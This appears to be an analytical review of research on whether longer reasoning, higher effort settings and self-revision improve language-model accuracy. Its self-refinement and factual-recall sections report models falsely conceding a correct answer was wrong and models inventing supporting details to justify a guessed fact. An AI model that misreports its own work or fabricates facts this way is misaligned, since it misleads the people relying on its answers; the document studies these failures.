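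Ghosal and colleagues also forced traces to an exact length, from 256 to 16,384 tokens, by inserting "Wait" as often as necessary and cutting the trace off at the target. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, voting beat this method by about 47 points. The exact-length traces therefore scored about 25 points below the other forced traces, although their lengths were similar. Length alone can't explain a gap that large, and the abrupt cut may be partly responsible.

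### Do longer traces only scatter the answers?

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains in accuracy are largely an illusion. They say that adding "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied but doesn't improve its reasoning. With a little more variety, some answers are right by chance, but too much scatters them so widely that fewer are right.

They illustrate this with answers that lie along a line. The model's answers form a bell curve with spread s, centered at a distance d from the right answer. The reward is highest at the right answer and falls off as another bell curve, with width r. The average reward is then

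1/√(2π(r² + s²)) × exp(−d² / (2(r² + s²)))

As s grows, the exponential term rises because more answers come close to the right one, but the fraction in front of it falls because the answers are spread more thinly. If d is larger than r, the reward is highest when s² = d² − r². If d is smaller than r, the answers are already close enough that any increase in s lowers the reward. The table shows both cases with r set to 1.

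| Spread of answers | Reward if the center is off by 3 | Reward if the center is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.010 | 0.357 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.073 | 0.178 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| 8 | 0.046 | 0.049 |

So scattered answers can produce a peak. But the calculation cannot show that early gains in a real model are an illusion, because it assumes that reasoning does not improve. It keeps d, the distance between the center of the model's answers and the right answer, fixed however long the model reasons. If the first few insertions instead moved the center from 3 units away to 1, with the spread unchanged at 1, the reward would rise from 0.030 to 0.220. Widening the spread with the center still 3 units away never raises the reward above 0.081.

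The GSM8K result is also hard to explain by scatter. The model started with 82.2% of its answers right, and on most of those questions more scatter can only lower accuracy, as in the last column. Accuracy can rise from there only if a wrong answer is more than 4.6 times as likely to become right as a right answer is to become wrong. Random variation would tend to make right answers the more likely to change, since almost every number is a wrong answer. The first insertions of "Wait" probably led the model to find and correct real mistakes.

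Ghosal and colleagues offer direct evidence that a model's answers become more scattered as its reasoning gets longer. After each "Wait" they sampled several answers and measured their entropy, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and grows as the answers vary more. With the smallest model on GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136. On MATH-500 it rose from 0.02 at 2,657 tokens to 0.12 at 4,983, while accuracy improved by 1.5 points. By 16,109 tokens, entropy had reached 3.0 and accuracy had fallen to 78.3%, from 83.2% without "Wait".

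An entropy of 3.0 is too high to come only from different solutions to the problem. With 78.3% of answers right, the other 21.7% would have to be spread over about 90,000 different wrong answers per question (or about 1,300 if the unit is bits). More likely, the measure also includes differences in wording, because it uses the probability of the exact text the model writes. Long forced reasoning may well make answers less certain, but these figures don't show by how much and can't show whether the uncertainty caused the errors.

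Comparing majority votes at each length would be a better test. If "Wait" only makes the answers vary more, without changing the most common one, a vote among many answers should be equally accurate at 385 and 1,100 tokens. If the vote at 1,100 tokens is more accurate, the reasoning has improved.

Accuracy does decline later, but under unusual conditions. At 15,980 tokens, the model's reasoning on grade-school problems was about 41 times its natural length, because the researchers had inserted a word that hints at a mistake each time it was about to end. A model trained on traces that end once the problem is solved has presumably seen very little text like this. When a model continues without being forced to, there is usually a reason, such as an unfinished calculation.

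### More steps, more chances to slip

Another explanation is that errors accumulate over longer solutions. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but it also adds chances to make a mistake, and one mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *When More Is Less* that accuracy rises and then falls as solutions get longer, in both actual language models and theoretical ones, and they attribute the fall to these accumulated errors.

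A simple version of the argument can be written down with a problem of difficulty T, a model of capability M and a solution of N steps. Suppose the chance that a step is too hard for the model is T/(NM), which shrinks as the steps get smaller. Suppose also that any step, however easy, has a fixed chance ε of a slip, such as copying a number wrongly. If one mistake is enough to ruin the answer,

accuracy = [(1 − T/(NM)) × (1 − ε)]^N

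Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best number of steps:

best N = (T/M) × Z/(Z + 1), where Z = W₋₁(−(1 − ε)/e)

W₋₁ is one branch of the Lambert W function, which recovers w from the value of we^w. The only thing that matters here is that Z depends on ε alone. With a 1% chance of a slip, the formula reduces to

best N = 7.7 × T/M

Doubling the difficulty therefore doubles the best number of steps, and doubling the capability halves it. Wu and colleagues also found in controlled experiments that the best length grew with difficulty and fell with capability.

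| T/M | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong model or easy problem) | 55% | 56% | 55% | 51% | 44% | 32% |
| 1 | 25% | 30% | 32% | 30% | 26% | 19% |
| 2 (weak model or hard problem) | 0% | 6% | 9% | 10% | 9% | 7% |

Accuracy declines only because of slips that smaller steps do not prevent. If ε were zero, more steps would always help. The peaks are also fairly flat. In the middle row, using four times the best number of steps lowers accuracy only from 32% to 26%.

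The main weakness of this version is that it assumes any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Reasoning models often correct their mistakes, and with enough correction accuracy would level off, as it does in the equation for repeated revision, instead of sinking toward zero. The formula also fits the "Wait" experiments poorly. Steps added after a finished answer do not make the earlier steps easier, so under the formula they could only introduce mistakes. Accuracy would then have dropped from the first insertion, but on GSM8K it went up.

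The effect of difficulty also doesn't favor this explanation over scatter. In the bell-curve calculation, the best spread grows with the distance between the model's usual answer and the right one. If longer traces mean more spread, accuracy should also peak at longer traces for hard questions and weak models under the scatter explanation.

### Which kind of difficulty calls for a longer trace

Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, tried to break down the vague idea of "difficulty". They gave 15 models ten kinds of puzzle, such as tracking swapped objects or evaluating nested logical expressions. They gave no instructions about length and grouped the answers by token count. For each model and kind of puzzle, accuracy was highest at a particular length, which they call the critical length.

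The researchers described each puzzle as a machine that moves from one state to another. To check whether the string 00110 contains an even number of ones, for example, a solver can read one digit at a time and track whether the count so far is even or odd, which takes two states and five moves. They then varied the number of states and the number of moves separately. Critical length was strongly correlated with the number of moves (0.80 on average over 11 models) but only weakly with the number of states (0.23). Long traces seem to help mainly when a puzzle requires many steps in order, and much less when it requires keeping more possibilities apart at each step.

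Lee and colleagues then used the number of moves and states to predict the critical length for new puzzles, and kept only answers near that length. Accuracy rose from 94.3% to 97.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 83.8% to 87.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. For Llama 3.1 8B it stayed at 55.2%.

Some length will always have the highest score, even if the differences are noise, so finding a critical length proves little. The gains on new puzzles are better evidence that length is related to accuracy. But the models chose these lengths themselves, so discarding very long answers may have helped only because failed attempts tend to run long.

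They found that reasoning models had longer critical lengths than ordinary language models, although reasoning models are generally more capable. This seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' rule that stronger models need fewer steps, but the likely reason is that reasoning models were trained to write differently, with more checking and more false starts. The rule is more plausible for models trained in similar ways.

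### Larger models and abandoned answers

Ghosal and colleagues tested only small models. *When More Thinking Hurts* covers two models with 32 billion parameters, one distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and one, s1, built by Muennighoff and colleagues. The researchers used the same method to force traces to exact lengths, from 500 to 16,000 tokens. These are the accuracies on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025.

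| Token budget | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

This looks much more like a plateau than like the collapse on GSM8K. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, R1-32B lost 0.9 points, or about half a problem. The paper describes deterministic sampling, and a single run cannot lose half a problem, so the scores need some explanation. On GPQA Diamond, the model's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or by five questions.

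The best token budget again depended on difficulty, ranging on MATH-500 from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest. That would help explain why forcing models to use 16,000 tokens lowered accuracy much more on grade-school problems than on competition problems, although the models also differed in size.

The paper's count of abandoned answers cannot be right as described. For R1-32B on AIME, it reports 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. That would be a net gain of 111 right answers on a test with 60 problems. It also reports 61 right-to-wrong changes from 8,000 tokens onward, although the full range, which includes these, has only 31. The claim that right-to-wrong changes begin to outnumber wrong-to-right changes at about 7,000 tokens rests on these counts, so it deserves little weight.

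A manual check of 80 lost answers found that in 54 cases, the model explicitly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried a different method and made a mistake applying it. In the other ten, its reasoning became repetitive and it changed its answer for no clear reason. The check shows that models sometimes abandon right answers after reconsidering them, but not how often this happens compared with successful corrections. The experimenters had also been inserting a word that prompts reconsideration.

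To test whether the forcing caused the harm, the researchers also let R1-32B stop by itself on AIME and MATH-500 problems. It was right 71.9% of the time when it used fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% when it used more than 12,000. They take this to confirm that the harm also occurs without forcing. But the unforced traces over 8,000 tokens came mostly from hard problems, so difficulty alone could explain the gap.

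### Effort settings in current models

People who use today's leading models choose an effort setting and let the model decide how much to reason. They rarely insert "Wait". Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the company trains its models to behave differently at each setting, including how certain they must be before they treat a task as finished. Running a model at its highest setting therefore relies on behavior it was trained for, unlike suppressing its end marker.

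The most complete public results are for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis scored it at five settings on an index that combines nine tests of coding, science and office work. The overall scores below are from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, and the costs and scores by field are from its *Claude Fable 5.1 vs K2-V2*.

| Effort | Overall | Finance | Strategy and operations | Legal | Healthcare | Cost per task |
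|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 48 | 51 | 47 | 44 | $4.47 |
| Medium | 43 | 47 | 52 | 48 | 45 | $5.56 |
| High | 47 | 50 | 54 | 50 | 48 | $7.54 |
| Xhigh | 50 | 54 | 56 | 54 | 51 | $10.85 |
| Max | 49 | 54 | 58 | 54 | 51 | $12.99 |

The overall score rises by 12 points from low to xhigh effort, then falls by one at max. A one-point drop is weak evidence of harm, especially when scores are rounded. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found scores of 58 at low, 65 at xhigh and 66 at max, with max using 11 times as many tokens as low. Together, the results suggest that the model improves a good deal up to xhigh and then levels off.

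If the one-point drop is real, it probably comes from programming and science. None of the four fields in the table got worse between xhigh and max, and strategy and operations gained two points. The overall index also includes four tests not counted in those fields, which cover software projects, work in a computer terminal and physics problems.

On tasks like these, a model can score lower at high effort because it runs out of time or tokens before answering, rather than because it reasons worse. This becomes more likely as effort increases. At its top setting, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 took 44.1 minutes per task, compared with a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. To separate the causes, a tester would have to count the runs that hit a limit and repeat them with more time or tokens. If the score recovered, the limits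 had caused the drop, but if the model finished and still gave worse answers, the extra effort had done harm.

In other tests, scores rose clearly with more reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on realistic office tasks and scored it by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. Scores spanned 407 points across effort settings, and the highest setting used about eight times as many tokens as the lowest. With a gap that large, the better setting would be expected to win about 91% of direct comparisons. On a hard set of programming tasks, Claude Fable 5 rose from roughly 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, according to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that takes its figures from Anthropic's report.

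Some scores barely change with reasoning effort. On the same programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5% to 6% at every setting, apparently because the tasks were too hard for it. Natural20's *mythos 5 just got released* reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium, high and xhigh effort. It had almost no room to improve, and the extra effort did not lower its score.

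The top setting was not the best on at least one test, Vending-Bench, a long simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 to say that the model performed best at the high setting rather than at max. One result from a long simulation could easily reflect luck, and the business could have done worse at max for reasons other than longer reasoning.

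Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* advises developers to start at high effort, which gives most of the gain from raising effort. Moving from medium to high raised scores on most of the coding and office-work tests the company tracks. Above high, gains varied by task. On Anthropic's internal coding tests, xhigh raised scores only slightly further and used many more tokens.

The company's published benchmark table fits that advice, but it is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* generally gives each model's score at its highest effort. The exceptions include Fable 5.2's scores of 49.1% on the programming test FrontierCode, at xhigh effort, and 41.3% on a test of paid freelance projects, at high effort, as well as Google's Gemini 4 Carbon's 41.1% on FrontierCode, at medium effort. The models may have scored best at those settings, or longer runs may have been too slow or expensive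 to complete.

Effort settings are also an imprecise way to study reasoning length. Anthropic notes in its developer documentation that effort affects everything the model writes, including its use of tools, such as running code. A higher score may therefore come from an additional software test rather than from longer reasoning. Fable 5.2 is also more likely to stop before finishing a task at lower settings, so part of its improvement with effort may come from completing more tasks. A higher setting does not guarantee more tokens either. On one prompt, the programmer Simon Willison found that Fable 5.1 used 1,998 tokens at low effort and 1,977 at medium.

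These scores, nearly all for Claude models, show that models trained to use more effort can get better average results by using several times as many tokens, with at most small losses at the highest effort levels. But an average over nine varied tests can hide a decline on a particular kind of question. The scores also don't rule out that a current model would get worse if forced to reason for 40 times its natural length.

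## Tasks on which longer reasoning goes wrong

Gema and colleagues wrote new questions to find cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested them on nine models from 2025: three Claude models, three from OpenAI's o series, and the open models Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers compared short and long reasoning in two ways. In the budget experiments, they gave Claude and the open models a budget of up to 16,384 tokens in the prompt and told them to use all of it. They ran the OpenAI models at low, medium and high effort instead. In the ranking experiments, they mentioned no budget in the prompt and sorted five answers to each question by length. If accuracy declines with length in a ranking, that may just mean that failing attempts run long, so the budget experiments are better evidence that longer reasoning does harm.

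### Irrelevant numbers and code

The question about the apple and the orange is one of 2,500, each containing one to five irrelevant statements, or distractors. Another asks how many games you have if you have a board game and a video game. It adds that there is a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability that they came from certain friends, and that a friend thinks you probably have an even number of games and are very unlikely to have more than 38. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 correctly answered two. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it answered 26. It reached the correct answer more than once while reasoning, but kept returning to the percentages because their precision seemed significant. It finally multiplied 13 by two, which gave an even number below 38. This is a clear case of harmful overthinking, because the model had found the right answer for the right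 reason before dropping it.

In the budget experiments, accuracy fell for all three Claude models. In a further test with several distractors, it still fell for all three when the prompt said they did not need to use the whole budget, so the instruction to use every token was not the only cause. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 stayed nearly perfect at every effort level, though o3 also wrote shorter traces. Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B improved from no reasoning to a little reasoning, then leveled off.

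R1's accuracy dropped the most. With five distractors, it was right about 70% of the time in its shortest reasoning traces and 30% in its longest. But those figures come from ranking its traces by length, and R1 showed no clear decline when the researchers raised its reasoning budget. The researchers also ran a compressed version of R1, which may be easier to confuse than the full model.

When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly perfect to about 80% as its reasoning budget grew. All three OpenAI models improved with more reasoning effort but remained less accurate than Opus 4, even after its decline.

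Distractors about AI alignment, cognitive biases or philosophy did almost no harm; the largest drop was about two percentage points. Gema and colleagues suggest that models can more easily dismiss material from an unrelated field. But one of these distractors mentioned a total of four items, which seems at least as relevant to counting as a snippet of code, so it is hard to predict which distractors will do harm.

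*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a replication, though its seven models also date from 2025. They added random documents, old chats or misleading passages to the questions in 11 existing datasets. The misleading passages cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. They also ranked reasoning traces by length. Without the added text, longer traces were less accurate on two datasets and more accurate on two others, but with it they were less accurate on all of them. This fits the distraction account, though such a ranking is weak evidence that longer reasoning lowers accuracy. It is still unknown how easily the leading models of late 2026 are distracted on such questions.

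### Trivial questions that resemble famous ones

The birthday paradox is the surprising fact that a room needs only 23 people for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. Gema and colleagues wrote a question that gives the chance of a shared birthday in a room of n people and then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. (Google DeepMind put a question of this kind on a recruitment page to catch applicants who were using a language model.)

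On 812 questions like this, Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate as their reasoning budgets grew. They typically began by naming the paradox, then applied the standard method for solving it. OpenAI's o3 did better when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, presumably because these made the paradox harder to recognize. OpenAI does not reveal o3's reasoning, so only the scores support that explanation. In the ranking experiment, o3's short and long traces were about equally accurate, so the familiar wording probably misled it however long it reasoned.

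### Predicting a student's grade

Another task uses survey records of real students. The model predicts a student's grade, from 0 to 10, based on their stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and other activities. Study time is the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades.

When Opus 4 predicted the grades of 500 students, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep, stress and physical activity as its reasoning budget grew. One student studied for 6.2 hours, slept for 6.4 and spent nine on physical activity. The student's actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with 16,384. When reasoning at length, it concluded that the student must be exhausted.

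The longer reasoning was wrong about these students, but the mistake was understandable. In the records that Gema and colleagues print, the five activities always add up to exactly 24 hours, so "physical activity" probably includes whatever time was left over. Opus 4 noticed the total but still took the nine hours of physical activity literally. A person who read the figure that way might also expect the student to be tired and have poor grades. The quick guess was better here because it didn't take the misleading figure into account.

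When the models predicted a student's grade, more reasoning increased the error for four of the nine and reduced it for Qwen3-32B. The other four showed no clear trend. When the prompt also included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model's predictions improved, and the reasoning budget made no difference except for o3-mini. The models looked for similar students among the examples. For a woman who studied 9.5 hours a day, Opus 4 found another who studied 9.4 hours and had a grade of 8.98. It predicted 8.9 for the first woman, whose actual grade was also 8.98.

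Examples help only if they resemble the case in question. In an artificial version of the task, the link between study time and grades differed between groups of students. Examples from the student's own group gave a typical error of 0.2 to 0.25 grade points. With examples from a different group, the error was 1.2 to 1.5, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning did not reduce it.

### Logic grids

In a logic grid, or zebra puzzle, several people stand in a row, and each has a different hobby, sport, favorite flower and so on. The solver combines dozens of clues to answer a question such as where the Tennessee Titans fan is standing. The 200 puzzles came from an existing benchmark, and a solver that makes no false starts can finish even the largest in only about 6,400 tokens.

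In the ranking experiment, all nine models were less accurate when their reasoning traces were longer. The models tended to work through the clues systematically in short traces, but in long ones they tried one arrangement after another and repeatedly rechecked deductions they had already made.

The budget experiments gave nearly the opposite result. Larger budgets improved accuracy overall for the three Claude models and o3-mini, though Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 dipped in the middle of the range before recovering. The others showed no clear trend. (The paper describes R1 as getting much worse in one place and as flat or noisy in another.)

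Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose how long to reason. It is at least as likely that the models wrote long traces and second-guessed themselves because they were already failing. If length itself lowered accuracy, larger reasoning budgets should have lowered it too, and they did not. But Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 wrote longer traces without a budget than with one, so extra reasoning may still do harm at those lengths.

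### How often accuracy fell

The table shows how many of the nine models got worse, got better or showed no clear trend in the budget experiments. The counts could be off by one or two because the paper describes a few results inconsistently.

| Task | Worse | Better | Flat or noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, irrelevant probabilities | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Counting, irrelevant code | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grades without examples | 4 | 1 | 4 |
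| Grades with examples | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Logic grids | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 23 |

Longer reasoning helped as often as it hurt, and about half of the combinations showed no clear trend. Eight of the 11 declines were in Claude models. One developer's training may explain much of the effect, but this is only a guess because the test included so few developers.

Existing test sets showed even less harm. Gema and colleagues ran Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 on four sets of grade-school arithmetic, including GSM8K and a version of it with irrelevant sentences added. Accuracy hardly changed as the budget rose, but the models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems whatever their budget. The small model in the "Wait" experiments also stayed accurate on GSM8K at about that length and got worse only when its reasoning ran much longer. The arithmetic results suggest that reasoning does little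 harm at the lengths models choose, but they don't show what would happen at 16,000 tokens.

The same three models also took nine tests on which larger language models had done worse than smaller ones. One test redefines π as 462 and checks whether the model still uses the usual value. More reasoning mostly helped or made no difference. On a test that asks for an unusual ending to a well-known phrase, Sonnet 4 did worse with reasoning than without it, but its accuracy stayed level as the reasoning got longer. Longer reasoning does not seem to worsen whatever makes larger models fail on these tests.

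The researchers created their main tasks because standard tests had not shown the effect. The declines are good evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use, because people rarely ask questions like the ones tested, such as how many games they have right after listing both.

### Apple's simplest puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, compared models with and without extended thinking on puzzles whose difficulty could be adjusted. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without extended reasoning. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ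 − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 and eight need 255.

On the easiest puzzles, the models without extended thinking were at least as accurate as those with it, and they used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on moderately hard puzzles, but every model failed on the hardest. The traces from Claude's thinking mode suggest why thinking was of little use on easy puzzles. The model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In the Tower of Hanoi with up to four disks, later solutions in a trace were correct less often than earlier ones.

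The advantage on easy puzzles is not well established. Shojaee and colleagues used 25 attempts per model at each level, so one failure changes the score by four percentage points. In one comparison, they also gave both kinds of model the same number of tokens and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that writes shorter answers gets more attempts under that rule, so it could score higher without being more accurate per attempt.

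The main published objection, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, points out that some of the hard puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, which is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen also attributes failures to the length of the answers. At about ten tokens per move, the solution to a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi would not fit into the 64,000 tokens allowed. But most models were already failing by about eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that the models cut their answers short rather than running out of tokens. When asked instead for a program that prints the moves, they did very well with 15 disks, though in too few trials to settle the matter.

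A partial rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), supports some of this. It used only solvable river crossings, and the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. When asked for just a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the need for a long answer, the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Neither reply gives a reason to doubt the result for easy puzzles. More attempts at those puzzles, with one model at several reasoning budgets, would test that result better.

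### Questions with nothing to work out

*DNR Bench* (short for "Don't Reason"; Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 trick questions that call for a brief reply or a refusal. One gives the location of a child's concert stall and the tempo of the music, then asks for the color of the stage curtains. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 wrote over 27,000 tokens in reply, including the same passage 120 times. Another question describes a recipe in which two supposedly equal portions of milk cannot be equal. A 32-billion-parameter model identified the contradiction early, then continued for more than 29,000 tokens.

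These examples show wasted reasoning, but the accuracy scores are weaker evidence than they seem because the main comparison counts an answer only if it arrives within 1,000 tokens. A longer trace fails even if it ends in the right answer. R1 scored zero in four of the five categories, while GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, scored between 16% and 100%. When the researchers explained how to handle such questions and removed the limit, R1 and o3-mini did better than GPT-4o on average.

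Bamgbose and colleagues also ran OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models at three effort settings, which is a fairer test of longer reasoning. Adding up their scores by category gives these totals out of 150.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 45 | 45 | 42 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 56 | 61 |

Neither model showed a clear trend. Both did badly on the unanswerable questions at every setting, so their trouble with trick questions does not seem to come from reasoning too long.

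### Recalling facts

Reasoning can help a model work out an answer, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned, such as someone's birthday. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without a search tool. The researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure, and counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

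Accuracy stayed mostly flat as the models reasoned for longer. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over six percentage points on the SimpleQA question set when their budgets rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but mainly because the smallest budget had often cut off their reasoning. They gained nothing more at 2,048 tokens.

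The share of wrong answers changed much more. On SimpleQA, it rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Longer reasoning had made the model more willing to guess, and the guesses were usually wrong. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show this harm to people who rely on the answers.

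Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 instead gave fewer wrong answers as they reasoned for longer, but again the change came mostly from refusals. In 93% of the SimpleQA cases where Grok-3 mini avoided an earlier error, it declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues suspect a form of confirmation bias. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had "maybe" received an honor in 2005. It then made up supporting details, sounded fairly sure of the year, and gave it as its answer, which was wrong. As further evidence, they report that the final wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. These percentages are less persuasive than the example, because the high-effort traces were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after about three times as many tokens at high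 effort.

They also prove a limit on what reasoning can achieve without outside information. Let m be the number of equally likely answers, and let I be the amount of information that the trained model contains about the right one. Then, however long the model reasons,

accuracy ≤ (I + log 2) / log m

If the answer is a date within a known century, m is about 36,500, and a model with no information about the date can be right at most 6.6% of the time. This bound is loose, since a blind guess would be right about once in 36,500 tries. Reasoning could still help under the theorem when a model has learned a fact but does not recall it at once. The theorem also does not imply that longer reasoning produces more wrong answers, because their number depends on how often the model guesses.

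On a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, more reasoning helped GPT-5 mini only when it had a search tool. Without the tool, it used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at high effort, but its accuracy stayed the same and its wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points. With the tool, more effort raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%.

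## Self-refinement: how repeated revision drifts from a good answer

A model that revises its own draft without outside comments or a search tool can improve the draft only by noticing something it missed while writing.

### Better style, hardly better mathematics

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write, criticize and revise its own drafts, using a separate prompt for each job. The feedback prompt includes examples of specific, usable comments. For instance, when a program added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, the model commented that this was slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2. All earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt. The loop runs for up to four rounds, and the last version is the output.

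These are GPT-4's results on five of the seven tasks.

| Task and measure | First draft | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies, share preferred | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text, share preferred | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Using up to 30 given words, words covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Speeding up programs, share improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Mathematics problems, share solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

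The dialogue scores come from raters comparing each draft with its revision, so the two scores add up to 100%, and a revision no better than its draft would have received about 50%. The reported gain of 49.2 points is the difference between the two scores, which makes the improvement look about twice as large as it was. Raters still preferred the revisions by three to one, which is a substantial margin.

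In mathematics, self-refinement did little because the model rarely found anything to change. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged wrong answers, the gain rose to over five points.

Some of the other gains came from clearer instructions. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the first prompt in the task with the given words never clearly asked for all the words, while the feedback prompt asked which were missing. With the original prompts, revision raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's coverage of the given words from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they added one sentence to the first prompt asking for all the words, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

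### Revision without the answer key

Earlier researchers had reported that revision also greatly improved reasoning. Huang and colleagues found that these experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. They then ran up to two rounds of revision, first with the key and then without it.

| Model and test | First answer | With the key | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key |
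|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Even the gains with the answer key are less impressive when compared with random guessing. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that picked an untried option at random whenever the key showed it was wrong would fix half of its wrong answers in two rounds. That would raise GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to its actual score, and GPT-4 to 91.0%, above its actual score.

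One of the example questions shows how a model can lose a right answer. Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. GPT-3.5's draft correctly gave $2.50 a day, or $75 in total. The next prompt told it to review the answer and find problems, although there were none. GPT-3.5 replied that it had made a mistake. It reasoned that four yogurts last two days and again got $2.50 a day, but then multiplied by 15, the number of packs, instead of by 30 days, which gave $37.50. When the last prompt told it to improve the answer, its response contained an apology and the same calculation.

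How much accuracy a model loses depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, its accuracy on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question. When they asked it to report any serious problems, accuracy fell to 88.0% and then recovered to 90.0%. The older Llama 2 lost far more accuracy with all three prompts they tried, falling from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5%.

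### Can a model recognize its right answers?

Huang and colleagues blame the losses on models' inability to judge their own reasoning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested this ability directly by having each model answer a question several times and then choose the best of its answers. A model that can recognize a right answer should choose one more often than random selection would.

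The difference between the models' choices and random picks was usually small. On GSM8K, Llama 2 70B's choices were right 46.2% of the time, compared with 44.0% for random picks. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 78.8% and 77.7%. In 54 of 56 tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions, the model's choices were not significantly better than random ones.

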